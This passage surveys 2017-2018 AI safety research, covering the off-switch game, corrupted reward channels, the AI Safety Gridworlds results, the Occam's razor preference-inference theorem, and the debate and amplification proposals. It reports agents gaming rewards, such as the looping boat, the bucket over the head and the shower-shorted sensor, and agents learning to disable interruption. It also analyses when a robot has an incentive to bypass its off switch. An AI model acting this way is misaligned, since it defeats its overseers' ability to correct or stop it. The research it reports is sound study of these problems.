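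Ian Goodfellow's workshop talk, as the Future of Life Institute report describes it, raised a problem for both of the year's main reward papers. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network confidently misclassify it. An advanced agent might find similar errors in its own reward function while trying to score highly. Goodfellow argued that uncertainty about what people want would not be enough protection, because the agent could be completely confident in a wrong answer. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* avoids lava only because it can detect its own uncertainty, and the Pong agents had already exploited a flaw in a learned reward.

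Another speaker, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compared reward functions to contracts. People who write a contract cannot foresee everything, and the parties may look for ways to follow its terms without doing what the other side wanted. Krakovna liked the comparison but thought designing reward functions was harder, because the parties to a contract share some common sense that artificial agents lack.

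## 2017 and 2018: Shutdown and corrupted rewards at IJCAI, and safety test environments on arXiv

In August 2017, four months before NIPS, IJCAI met in Melbourne with at least three safety papers in its proceedings. In two of them, the Berkeley group behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning studied when a robot should let a person overrule it. In the third, researchers from the Australian National University and DeepMind studied agents whose reward signal is wrong, the problem Goodfellow would raise in his workshop talk in December.

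### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues had tried to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for an agent that would prefer to keep the button working. Their robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot's goal is to get the human as much utility as it can. It moves first and has three options:

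1. act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U;
2. switch itself off, which is worth 0;
3. announce the action and wait, so that the human can allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and leaves its off switch alone, a rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

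Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other two options, whatever the robot believes. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the human's choice reveals whether U is positive, and free information never hurts a rational decision-maker.

The result depends on the human having a reason for pressing the button. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth only 1 in the example, and the robot would do better to act. A robot that regards shutdown as a random event therefore has no reason to prefer waiting. It can at most be indifferent, which is roughly the position Soares and colleagues had reached.

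### When the human makes mistakes

People are not perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler has poor judgement, so the car should not let the child switch it off.

The numerical example shows the trade-off. If the human makes the right decision with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* − 4, which is more than 2 only if *p* is above 0.6. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human has to be:

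| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should wait only if the human is more likely to be right than the robot is. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never makes mistakes, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

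The paper uses a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a β close to 0 makes her almost perfect and a very large β makes her choice random. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

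Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decision depends on U. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it equally often but at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much value a robot would produce for a range of customers if its designer exaggerated its uncertainty about what people want. The value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence, and exaggeration reduced it more when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot with almost no information about people's preferences will ask permission, but it will often propose the wrong action.

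The model covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what U is, and then decide for itself. In the MIRI paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey objected that a robot may also ignore a shutdown command if its beliefs about human values are badly wrong, for example if it assigns zero probability to what the person wants. The proof does not rule this out, because it relies on the robot's own estimate of the value of waiting.

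Other researchers changed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) described the original assumptions about beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic. It worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human send the robot messages, which could be costly. They again found that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

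### Obedience, and the route into the proceedings

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers a robot that receives orders and can decide whether to follow them. Suppose someone prefers coffee but asks for tea by mistake one time in five. An obedient robot brings the wrong drink a fifth of the time, while a robot that uses all the orders to infer the person's preference will soon bring coffee every time. The paper proves that, when the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers preferences can always do better than a blindly obedient one. However, this advantage depends on the robot being able to learn the preference. If the person wants tea on cold days and the robot cannot represent the weather, it may overrule correct orders.

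Both Berkeley papers had workshop versions or forerunners. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell had discussed the drawbacks of compliant robots at a NIPS workshop in December 2016. *The Off-Switch Game* appeared as a preprint in November 2016, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contributed it to AAAI's workshop on AI, ethics and society in San Francisco on 4 February 2017. IJCAI published it in its main track that summer. *Corrigibility* had reached an AAAI workshop two years earlier, but no larger conference is known to have considered it. *The Off-Switch Game* may have been easier to publish because it had a positive theorem and a simple game rather than a list of failed proposals like the one in *Corrigibility*, though IJCAI's reviews are not public.

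### Rewards that the agent cannot trust

In the off-switch game, the robot always perceives the human's decision correctly. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose evidence about their goal may be false, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. In another, a real agent trained on a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy.

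Their model adds a corruption function to an MDP. Each state *s* has a true reward *r* between 0 and 1, but the agent sees C_s(*r*). In the shower, C_s turns every reward into 1, and in a normal state it changes nothing. Ordinary random noise is easier to handle because an agent can revisit a state and average the rewards it sees, whereas the shower gives the same false reward each time. Everitt and colleagues measured an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy that knows the real situation.

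Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs every environment with a mirror image in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, and changes the corruption so that the agent sees the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. If it earns 80 points in 100 steps in one environment, it earns 20 in the other. For the household robot, the shower might be worthless and baking cakes good, or the reverse, and the robot cannot tell which from its observations.

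Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, since without restrictions the observed reward has no connection with the true one. The theorem shows that designers have to make some assumptions, so the paper assumes that at most *q* states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common.

Even then, two idealised agents can fail almost completely. One maximises the observed reward and may end up in the shower. The other treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, much as the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* treats its written function. If it cannot check which states are corrupt, it prefers whichever state looks best given its initial beliefs, and in the worst case that state is corrupt. With 100 risky states, either agent can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 point per step. Uncertainty about the goal is therefore not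 enough to protect an agent that has no independent evidence.

### Cross-checking and quantilization

One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state without being in it. The household robot, for example, could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Everitt and colleagues proved that if at most *q* states are corrupt, an agent can learn all the true rewards when it can observe each one from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states. If two states may be corrupt, observing a reward from five states is enough, because at least three observations must be right and a majority vote gives the true value.

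Stories about human behaviour could meet this condition, since people can tell them almost anywhere and about almost anything. Careful human evaluations of the kind *Concrete Problems* had suggested could also meet it, if people give them in a safe place such as the laboratory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is less secure, because a person's action mostly reveals the value of nearby states. Safety researchers had been arguing informally about whether robots that use it were vulnerable, and the paper gives an example in which the robot always misreads the human's action in one state and wrongly decides to stay there. The example is much more contrived than the shower example, so such robots may still be safer than ordinary reinforcement learners.

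If no richer data are available, the agent can use a version of Taylor's quantilizer. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, setting δ to 0.968 gives the best guarantee. Under the paper's assumptions, at least 3.2 per cent of states have an observed reward that high, so the agent picks a corrupt one at most about 3.2 per cent of the time. Its expected true reward per step is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94.

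Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid that contained one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9, and most other tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The average true rewards were:

| Good tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
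|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's average observed reward was about 0.92, but its true reward was almost zero because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did much better when there were several good tiles, but their results varied widely between runs. With one good tile, the value of δ that the theory recommends (0.8) gave little improvement. High rewards were too rare on this grid for the guarantee to apply. The version of the agent for environments where it cannot stay in one place was too demanding to run, and the paper leaves a practical one to future work.

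### Whether IJCAI suited safety papers better

IJCAI published the obedience paper and a shorter version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) in a special track on AI and autonomy. IJCAI argued in the track's call for papers that self-driving cars, drones and personal assistants had turned some "largely abstract and theoretical" challenges into real ones. The programme (IJCAI, 2017) opened with "Provably beneficial AI", a keynote by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both Berkeley papers, and included a panel on whether AI and autonomy were a "current opportunity or future threat". The conference's keywords included social and philosophical ones, while NIPS 2016 had no subject area for safety.

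IJCAI, with its special track, was a more obvious venue for safety research than NIPS or ICML, but it is hard to tell how much the track mattered. The off-switch paper got into the main track, and NIPS also accepted similar papers, including the one on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and *Inverse Reward Design*. Nothing public shows whether the three IJCAI papers had been submitted to another conference first.

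IJCAI 2018 accepted another technical paper that would have suited NIPS. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh studied a robot that knows its task but doesn't know which changes to its surroundings its user would mind. The robot changes only what it has permission to change, and it can ask the user a limited number of questions.

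Suppose that crossing a carpet would save the robot 5 points and opening a door would save 3, and that it can ask the user about only one of them. If it asks about the door and the answer is no, it takes the long way round and may lose 5 points, since the user might not have minded it crossing the carpet. If it asks about the carpet, the most it can lose is 3, so it asks about the carpet. The paper gives an algorithm for finding the question with the smallest worst-case loss. This is a cautious approach to the side effects in *Concrete Problems*, but someone has to list the features of the world that might matter.

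IJCAI's separate tracks made a clearer difference for *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which had no new method. It surveyed research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that equal or exceed people at a wide variety of mental tasks. The paper appeared in the survey track, where reviewers could justify accepting it without a theorem or a better benchmark score. NIPS and ICML had no such track.

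The full version of the survey compares nine research agendas, two of them from MIRI. Everitt, Lea and Hutter had to infer three of the nine from recent publications. They found seven clusters of problems, including how to specify values, how to make systems accept correction and how to keep them secure against attack. The survey also covers predictions and public policy. To justify studying AGI before anyone knows whether it will exist, it compares this work to making buildings earthquake-safe in places where earthquakes are unlikely. A reviewer who rejected that argument could still have found the survey a useful guide to the literature.

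### "AI Safety Gridworlds"

The theoretical papers gave researchers definitions but few shared tests. In November 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, including Everitt, Krakovna and Orseau, tried to supply some in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They pointed out that datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had sped up other areas of machine learning, and that safety had no comprehensive set of test environments. They released nine small grids covering eight problems, with free code.

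An agent moves one square at a time on a grid no larger than ten by ten. In many of the environments, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Each environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. In four "specification" problems, this function differs from the reward. In the other four, which test robustness, the two are the same but something makes a high reward hard to achieve.

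The team trained two recent deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the grids:

| Problem | Environment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | A tile freezes the agent half the time, and a button prevents this | A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | A box blocks the shortest route, and the agent may push it into a corner for good | Both ignored whether they could move the box back |
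| Absent supervisor | A shortcut brings a punishment only if a supervisor is present | Both took the shortcut when unsupervised |
| Reward gaming | A boat earns points for arrow tiles. In a second grid, a bucket over the agent's head makes dry tomato plants look watered | Both went back and forth over one arrow and used the bucket |
| Self-modification | Whisky is worth 5 points but makes the agent act at random 90% of the time | Rainbow drank it. The test did not suit A2C |
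| Distributional shift | A bridge across lava moves by one square after training | Both failed, with average scores of −78.5 (A2C) and −72.5 (Rainbow) |
| Adversaries | A friend, an enemy or chance decides which of two boxes holds a reward | A2C did almost perfectly. Rainbow did badly against the enemy in the end |
| Safe exploration | Water around an island destroys the robot | Both reached the goal but entered the water over 100 times while learning |

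In the side-effects grid, pushing the box straight into the corner earns 45 points of reward and a safer detour earns 43, according to figures in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner, so the direct route earns more reward but scores lower on performance, with 35 points against 43.

The interruption grid gives the agent a stronger incentive. The direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42, but half the time the agent freezes and loses a point on every step until the episode ends at step 100, so the average is −29. Pressing the button makes the route 12 steps long and guarantees 38. A2C learned to press it, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. Rainbow did so only after the team changed its code to learn from the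 action it was forced to take, not the one it had proposed.

The same property made Rainbow fail the whisky test. The best plan after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold, and Q-learning assumes that the agent will follow the best plan, so Rainbow did not account for how it would stagger around. Rainbow learned to avoid the whisky when the team replaced its Q-learning rule with Sarsa's. A method that makes an agent safe to interrupt can therefore make it worse at coping with its own defects.

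### A benchmark without a method

Leike and colleagues responded to the objection that the specification problems are unfair because no agent can be expected to maximise a score it never sees. They accepted that the two algorithms had no mechanism for solving these problems and would be expected to fail. But they replied that real designers also leave things out of reward functions, and that an agent could still do well with a general preference for reversible actions or with human feedback from other environments. They also thought that specification deserved priority, because an agent that falls in lava loses reward and so has a reason to improve, while an agent with a faulty reward function has no reason to correct it.

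Readers could therefore have predicted most of what the experiments showed about A2C and Rainbow, at least for the specification problems. The team also discarded the worst quarter of the training runs to reduce variation, so the results may make both algorithms look better than they were. The main contribution was the environments. *Inverse Reward Design* had used similar toy grids, but it also offered reviewers a new method that beat a baseline. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reported baselines but proposed no method to compare with them.

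*AI Safety Gridworlds* stayed a preprint, and nothing in the paper shows whether the team submitted it to a conference. They said they wanted to make discussion of AI safety more concrete. They presented the grids as groundwork for a larger test suite and hoped a successor might one day be used for safety competitions. Everitt, Lea and Hutter listed the paper with *Concrete Problems* as a research agenda, so at least some early readers did not see it mainly as an experimental result.

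Researchers used the benchmark anyway. Krakovna and others later tested relative reachability, a penalty for side effects, on similar grids. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) listed the gridworlds first among benchmarks, followed by Safety Gym, which has simulated robots and more complicated movement. In 2026, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* used five of the grids and added matching office tasks, such as moving a database. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of the grids without telling them the goal, the rewards or what counted as safe.

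## 2018: An impossibility theorem at NeurIPS and three oversight proposals on arXiv

Most methods for learning what people want from their behaviour assume that people act well, or at least that their mistakes are random. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), posted in December of that year, proves that without some such assumption, behaviour is compatible with any values. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its 2018 meeting in Montreal, along with a sequel to the 2017 paper on human preferences. ICML accepted a faster algorithm for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Three proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge came out as preprints.

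### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The garden owner in the earlier example always carries parcels round the flower bed. The natural explanation is that she likes the flowers and is competent enough to protect them. Armstrong and Mindermann separate these two halves. A person has a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, habits and biases. A robot that watches her sees only the policy, π = *p*(R), and has to infer both R and *p* from it.

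Suppose that going round is worth 6 points to the owner and crossing the bed is worth −2. If she is rational, she goes round. But the robot could also reverse the sign of every reward and assume that she always picks the option she likes least:

| Explanation | Going round | Crossing the bed | How she chooses | What a robot serving this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, reward R | 6 | −2 | Takes the better route | Goes round |
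| Anti-rational, reward −R | −6 | 2 | Takes the worse route | Crushes the flowers |
| Indifferent, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Goes round whatever the values are | Anything |

If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then (−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R). The rational and anti-rational explanations therefore predict the same behaviour in every possible garden, so watching her in more gardens cannot separate them. More data about her behaviour would not help either, because the paper already assumes that the robot knows her policy perfectly. This is worse than the ambiguity in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a robot could narrow down a rational person's preferences by choosing the right tasks.

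The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. They then apply the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards from the IJCAI paper by Everitt and colleagues to show that the robot cannot rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible.

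### Why simplicity does not restore the true reward

No-free-lunch results usually no longer apply once a learner follows Occam's razor and prefers simple explanations. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Under the standard version of this preference, each extra bit in the program halves an explanation's initial probability.

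The argument that this does not help has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward can run one on the other and get the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are just the policy with a few instructions added. The indifferent planner with zero reward is one. Another gives the owner 1 point for every action she actually takes and nothing for any other, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward.
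3. These absurd pairs are therefore within a small number of bits, *c*, of the simplest compatible pair.
4. A sensible pair has to describe the owner's biases in detail, which takes many more bits.

Suppose the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits, *c* is 50 and the sensible pair takes 10,500. The absurd pairs then take at most 10,050, and the preference for simplicity makes each at least 2⁴⁵⁰ times as probable as the sensible one.

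Adding two minus signs to a program for the pair (*p*, R) turns it into a program for the anti-rational pair (−*p*, −R). The two programs are almost the same length, so simplicity is not enough to distinguish what the owner wants from its exact opposite. This holds in any programming language that can express such operations briefly. It could fail in a contrived language, such as one where the single character "0" stands for the true explanation.

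In the published version, Mindermann and Armstrong (the order of names changed) call the fourth step a conjecture and support it with evidence from psychology rather than a proof. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many details like this. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their own minds. Mindermann and Armstrong add that thinkers have sought a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, which suggests there may not be one but doesn't rule it out.

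Some of the absurd explanations are more dangerous than others. A robot that adopts −R would work against the owner. A robot that believes she gets 1 point for each thing she does would copy her, mistakes included. That may be harmless, but the robot could never do better than she does, and doing better is often the reason for inferring a reward function.

The theorem matters because designers have to supply assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which Mindermann and Armstrong call "normative assumptions". One line of code could exclude the case that people are anti-rational, which no designer would seriously believe, but many of the other assumptions are less obvious. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people often agree about each other's wishes and errors, and conclude that people must share such assumptions without having learned them from observation.

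### One hostile review, one glowing one and one changed score

Three reviews of the paper are public (NIPS, 2018). One reviewer found it "very high level, with strong claims but with very little actual facts" behind them. The paper included no experiments with people, and the reviewer wanted experimental evidence for its statements about human behaviour. The reviewer also doubted that it would have much impact, because it offered few solutions and existing methods for inferring rewards worked well enough despite the known ambiguity.

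Another reviewer praised the paper's "excellent quality, originality, and significance". The reviewer liked that the set-up was general enough to cover most existing methods, and thought the result gave other researchers a theoretical reason to model human irrationality. The reviewer's only complaints were about typos and a function whose purpose became clear late in a proof.

The third reviewer called the simplicity result "a novel and important insight in value alignment" but objected to the paper's claim to have introduced the no-free-lunch theorem. Everitt and colleagues had already proved it, and the reviewer gave the theorem's number in their paper. The reviewer also thought the formal version of the simplicity result depended on an unjustified assumption, whose coefficient of 5 seemed to be there only to make a proof work. An unspecified constant, if large, could also make the result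 unimpressive.

After reading the authors' reply, this reviewer accepted their explanation of the assumption and raised the score, but still saw little novelty in the first theorem. The published paper credits the regret bound to Everitt and colleagues, and its main text no longer includes the coefficient. The constant remains, and the paper requires only that it feel "intuitively low enough", which does not fully meet the reviewer's request for an upper bound.

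NeurIPS thus accepted a negative result with no experiments and no method. *Corrigibility*, which also consisted largely of proofs that something does not work, had appeared only at a workshop. The Occam's razor paper had the advantage of addressing inverse reinforcement learning, which many reviewers already used or studied. One of its reviewers also knew the safety literature well enough to find the earlier theorem.

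### Combining demonstrations with preferences

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons. An agent that starts by acting at random produces similar clips, so a person's choices between them teach it little. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per person per hour. The team therefore first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. The agent then improved by using a reward network trained on comparisons, much as in the 2017 paper.

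They ran experiments on nine Atari games. Three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) are hard because an agent has to explore a long way before it scores. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, and other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. A program with access to the true score made the comparisons in most runs, and human contractors made them in some.

According to the abstract, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven games, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough. The agent outplayed people on Pong and Enduro. Without demonstrations, it made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Qbert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the tester had played rather badly.

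Human comparisons were clearly worse than the program's in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in BeamRider. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this created what the paper calls "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating a useless movement. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalised the character's death, which doesn't lower the game's score.

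In another test, the team stopped updating the reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the networks, so their predicted reward climbed while their real scores collapsed. The team saw persistent exploitation only with frozen networks. When the comparisons continued during training, the annotator could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared. This supported the conclusion that the 2017 paper drew from its agent's endless Pong rallies, that people must keep judging as the agent changes.

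The conference published three reviews of this paper too, again under the name NIPS (2018). Two reviewers noted that it combined existing methods, but neither called it incremental, as a reviewer had called the 2017 paper. They were more worried about the program that stood in for people. One feared that it was passing the game's own reward to the agent in another form, which "really detracts from the argument of learning on environments with no reward". This reviewer wanted to see how the agent compared with one that could see the true reward, and whether people's time was better spent on extra demonstrations or on comparisons. The reviewer kept a rating of weak accept after the rebuttal.

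Another reviewer asked whether a person could tell a clip worth 23 points from one worth 24, as the program could. After the rebuttal, that reviewer still considered the assumption strong but raised the score, giving more weight to the paper's writing and scholarship. A third reviewer was troubled that the learned reward could differ from the true one. This is the problem that makes the work relevant to safety, though none of the three reviewers mentioned AI safety.

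### A faster algorithm at ICML

Malik and colleagues submitted an even more conventional paper to ICML. It presented a faster way to solve a problem defined in the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In their example, a human and a robot cook together. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the robot does not know which. At each step, each can add one of the three ingredients or do nothing.

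The 2016 method, which compares whole rules for the human, must consider 4² × 4 = 64 combinations at every step of this game. With six recipes, it would have to consider 16,384. The new method considers only the robot's four actions. It plans backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it has already computed how the robot would respond to each human action. It can then calculate the human's best action for each recipe directly. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting plan is still optimal, and reported speed-ups of several orders of magnitude for exact algorithms.

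The extra speed let the team study larger games, where the human began to teach. For example, someone who wants soup has a reason to start with tomatoes, because both recipes need bread and meat and only the tomatoes show which one the person wants. ICML's reviews are not public, but the paper had theorems, a baseline and a large measured improvement, which was the kind of evidence the conferences asked for in their written criteria.

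### "AI safety via debate"

Comparisons work only if people can recognise good behaviour. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how to train a system whose answers are too complicated for a person to check. They proposed training two copies of the system to win a debate in front of a human judge. Both copies see the question and give answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information.

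The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, the best strategy is to be honest, even when the debaters know far more than the judge. A debate can also be short, because it follows a single line of disagreement. For example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The debaters do not have to compare beaches or average temperatures, because each attacks the other's weakest point.

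Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The second figure should be two, so Bob challenges it. Alice then has to split that range too, and at least one of her new counts must be false. After four splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 15 is prime, which the judge can check without help. A billion numbers would take only about 30 splits.

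Irving and colleagues expressed this in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human with a judge H that can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning that its effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length:

| Help for the judge | What the judge evaluates | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|
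| None | H(*q*) | P |
| One agent offers evidence *x* | Is there an *x* that makes H(*q*, *x*) true? | NP |
| A second agent replies with *y* | Is there an *x* that survives every *y*? | Σ₂P |
| The two keep replying for polynomially many turns | The same, with many alternating turns | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. According to the theorem, perfect debaters can lead a suitable polynomial-time judge to the right answer to any of these problems. The proof is very short because it relies on a textbook result about PSPACE. Irving and colleagues described the comparison as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and real judges are not algorithms.

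In their main experiment, the judge was a neural network that had to identify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, while seeing only a few pixels. The researchers made one debater honest and the other a liar, and the two took turns revealing pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The judge's accuracy was:

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one claim |
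|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Committing in advance accounted for most of the difference with four pixels, because a dishonest debater is much harder to catch if it can switch digits halfway through. The honest debater's advantage suggests that honesty is the better strategy in this game. But the debaters were search programs that could query the judge thousands of times before each move, so the experiment does not show that training would make a learning system honest.

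The researchers also built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. They found lying to the judge extremely difficult, but they had played only informally and left proper tests to later work. They worried that people might believe whatever suited them, or fail to follow a debate about unfamiliar mathematics.

Later researchers took up these problems. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled the conditions under which honesty wins. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) pointed out that an honest debater in the original framework might need exponential computation, and designed versions that need only polynomial computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sketched an argument, based on debate, that an AI research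 agent would not sabotage its company's work, and listed what researchers would still have to solve to make the argument convincing.

### "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts"

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, another way to supervise hard tasks, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person who cannot answer a question may still be able to divide it into easier ones. Someone comparing two transit system designs, for example, could ask separately about costs, risks and which groups of passengers each would serve. The AI system answers the smaller questions, the person combines the answers, and the system learns to give the combined answer by itself. It can then help with harder questions.

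One of their test problems resembles shuffling cards. A fixed shuffle moves each of 64 cards to a new position, and the system has to work out where a given card will be after, say, 20 shuffles. The expert asks the system where the card will be after 10, and then where a card in that position will be after another 10. At first the system's answers are random. But the expert can look up the result of a single shuffle, so the system can learn to answer for two shuffles, then four or five, and eventually 20, without ever being given the right answer to the full question.

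There were five such problems, including finding the shortest path through a network and adding up selected values of a function. A hand-written program served as the expert, and a second neural network learned to imitate how it divided questions, so the researchers did not have to call the program every time. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls, depending on the problem. Ordinary supervised learning, which was trained on the correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned all five tasks, though it took somewhat more training steps than supervised learning and about twice as much computation per question.

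The two example counts measure different things, since dividing a question is much easier than answering it. The useful result was that the process stayed stable even though the system learned from answers that depended on its own earlier mistakes. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments could not show whether people can divide up realistic problems. They argued that human organisations regularly do more than any individual could, and that copies of an AI system would not have to manage internal politics.

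### "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling"

In the third preprint, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research agenda for extending the approach of the two preference-learning papers, in which one network learns what the user wants and an agent learns how to achieve it. They assumed that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

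In recursive reward modelling, previously trained agents help a person evaluate results that are too hard to evaluate alone. A user who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, cannot read thousands of drafts. The user would first train simpler agents by reward modelling to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, then judge each draft with their help. The paper treats the method as a form of iterated amplification that uses rewards where Christiano and colleagues used imitation.

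The helpers have to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks the plot for contradictions, the novelist is free to introduce them. The helpers' mistakes could also build up from one level to the next, and Leike and colleagues left open whether training could correct them. They discussed five main obstacles, including the amount of feedback people would have to give and agents that exploit the learned reward, which they called "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They listed ten approaches that might help, and warned readers not to treat the agenda as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

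Their other example is an agent that writes research papers, which they thought feasible because peer reviewers routinely assess work they could not easily have produced. The NIPS 2014 experiment gives some reason to doubt that such assessments are reliable, since a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Whether the preprints would have fitted a main track

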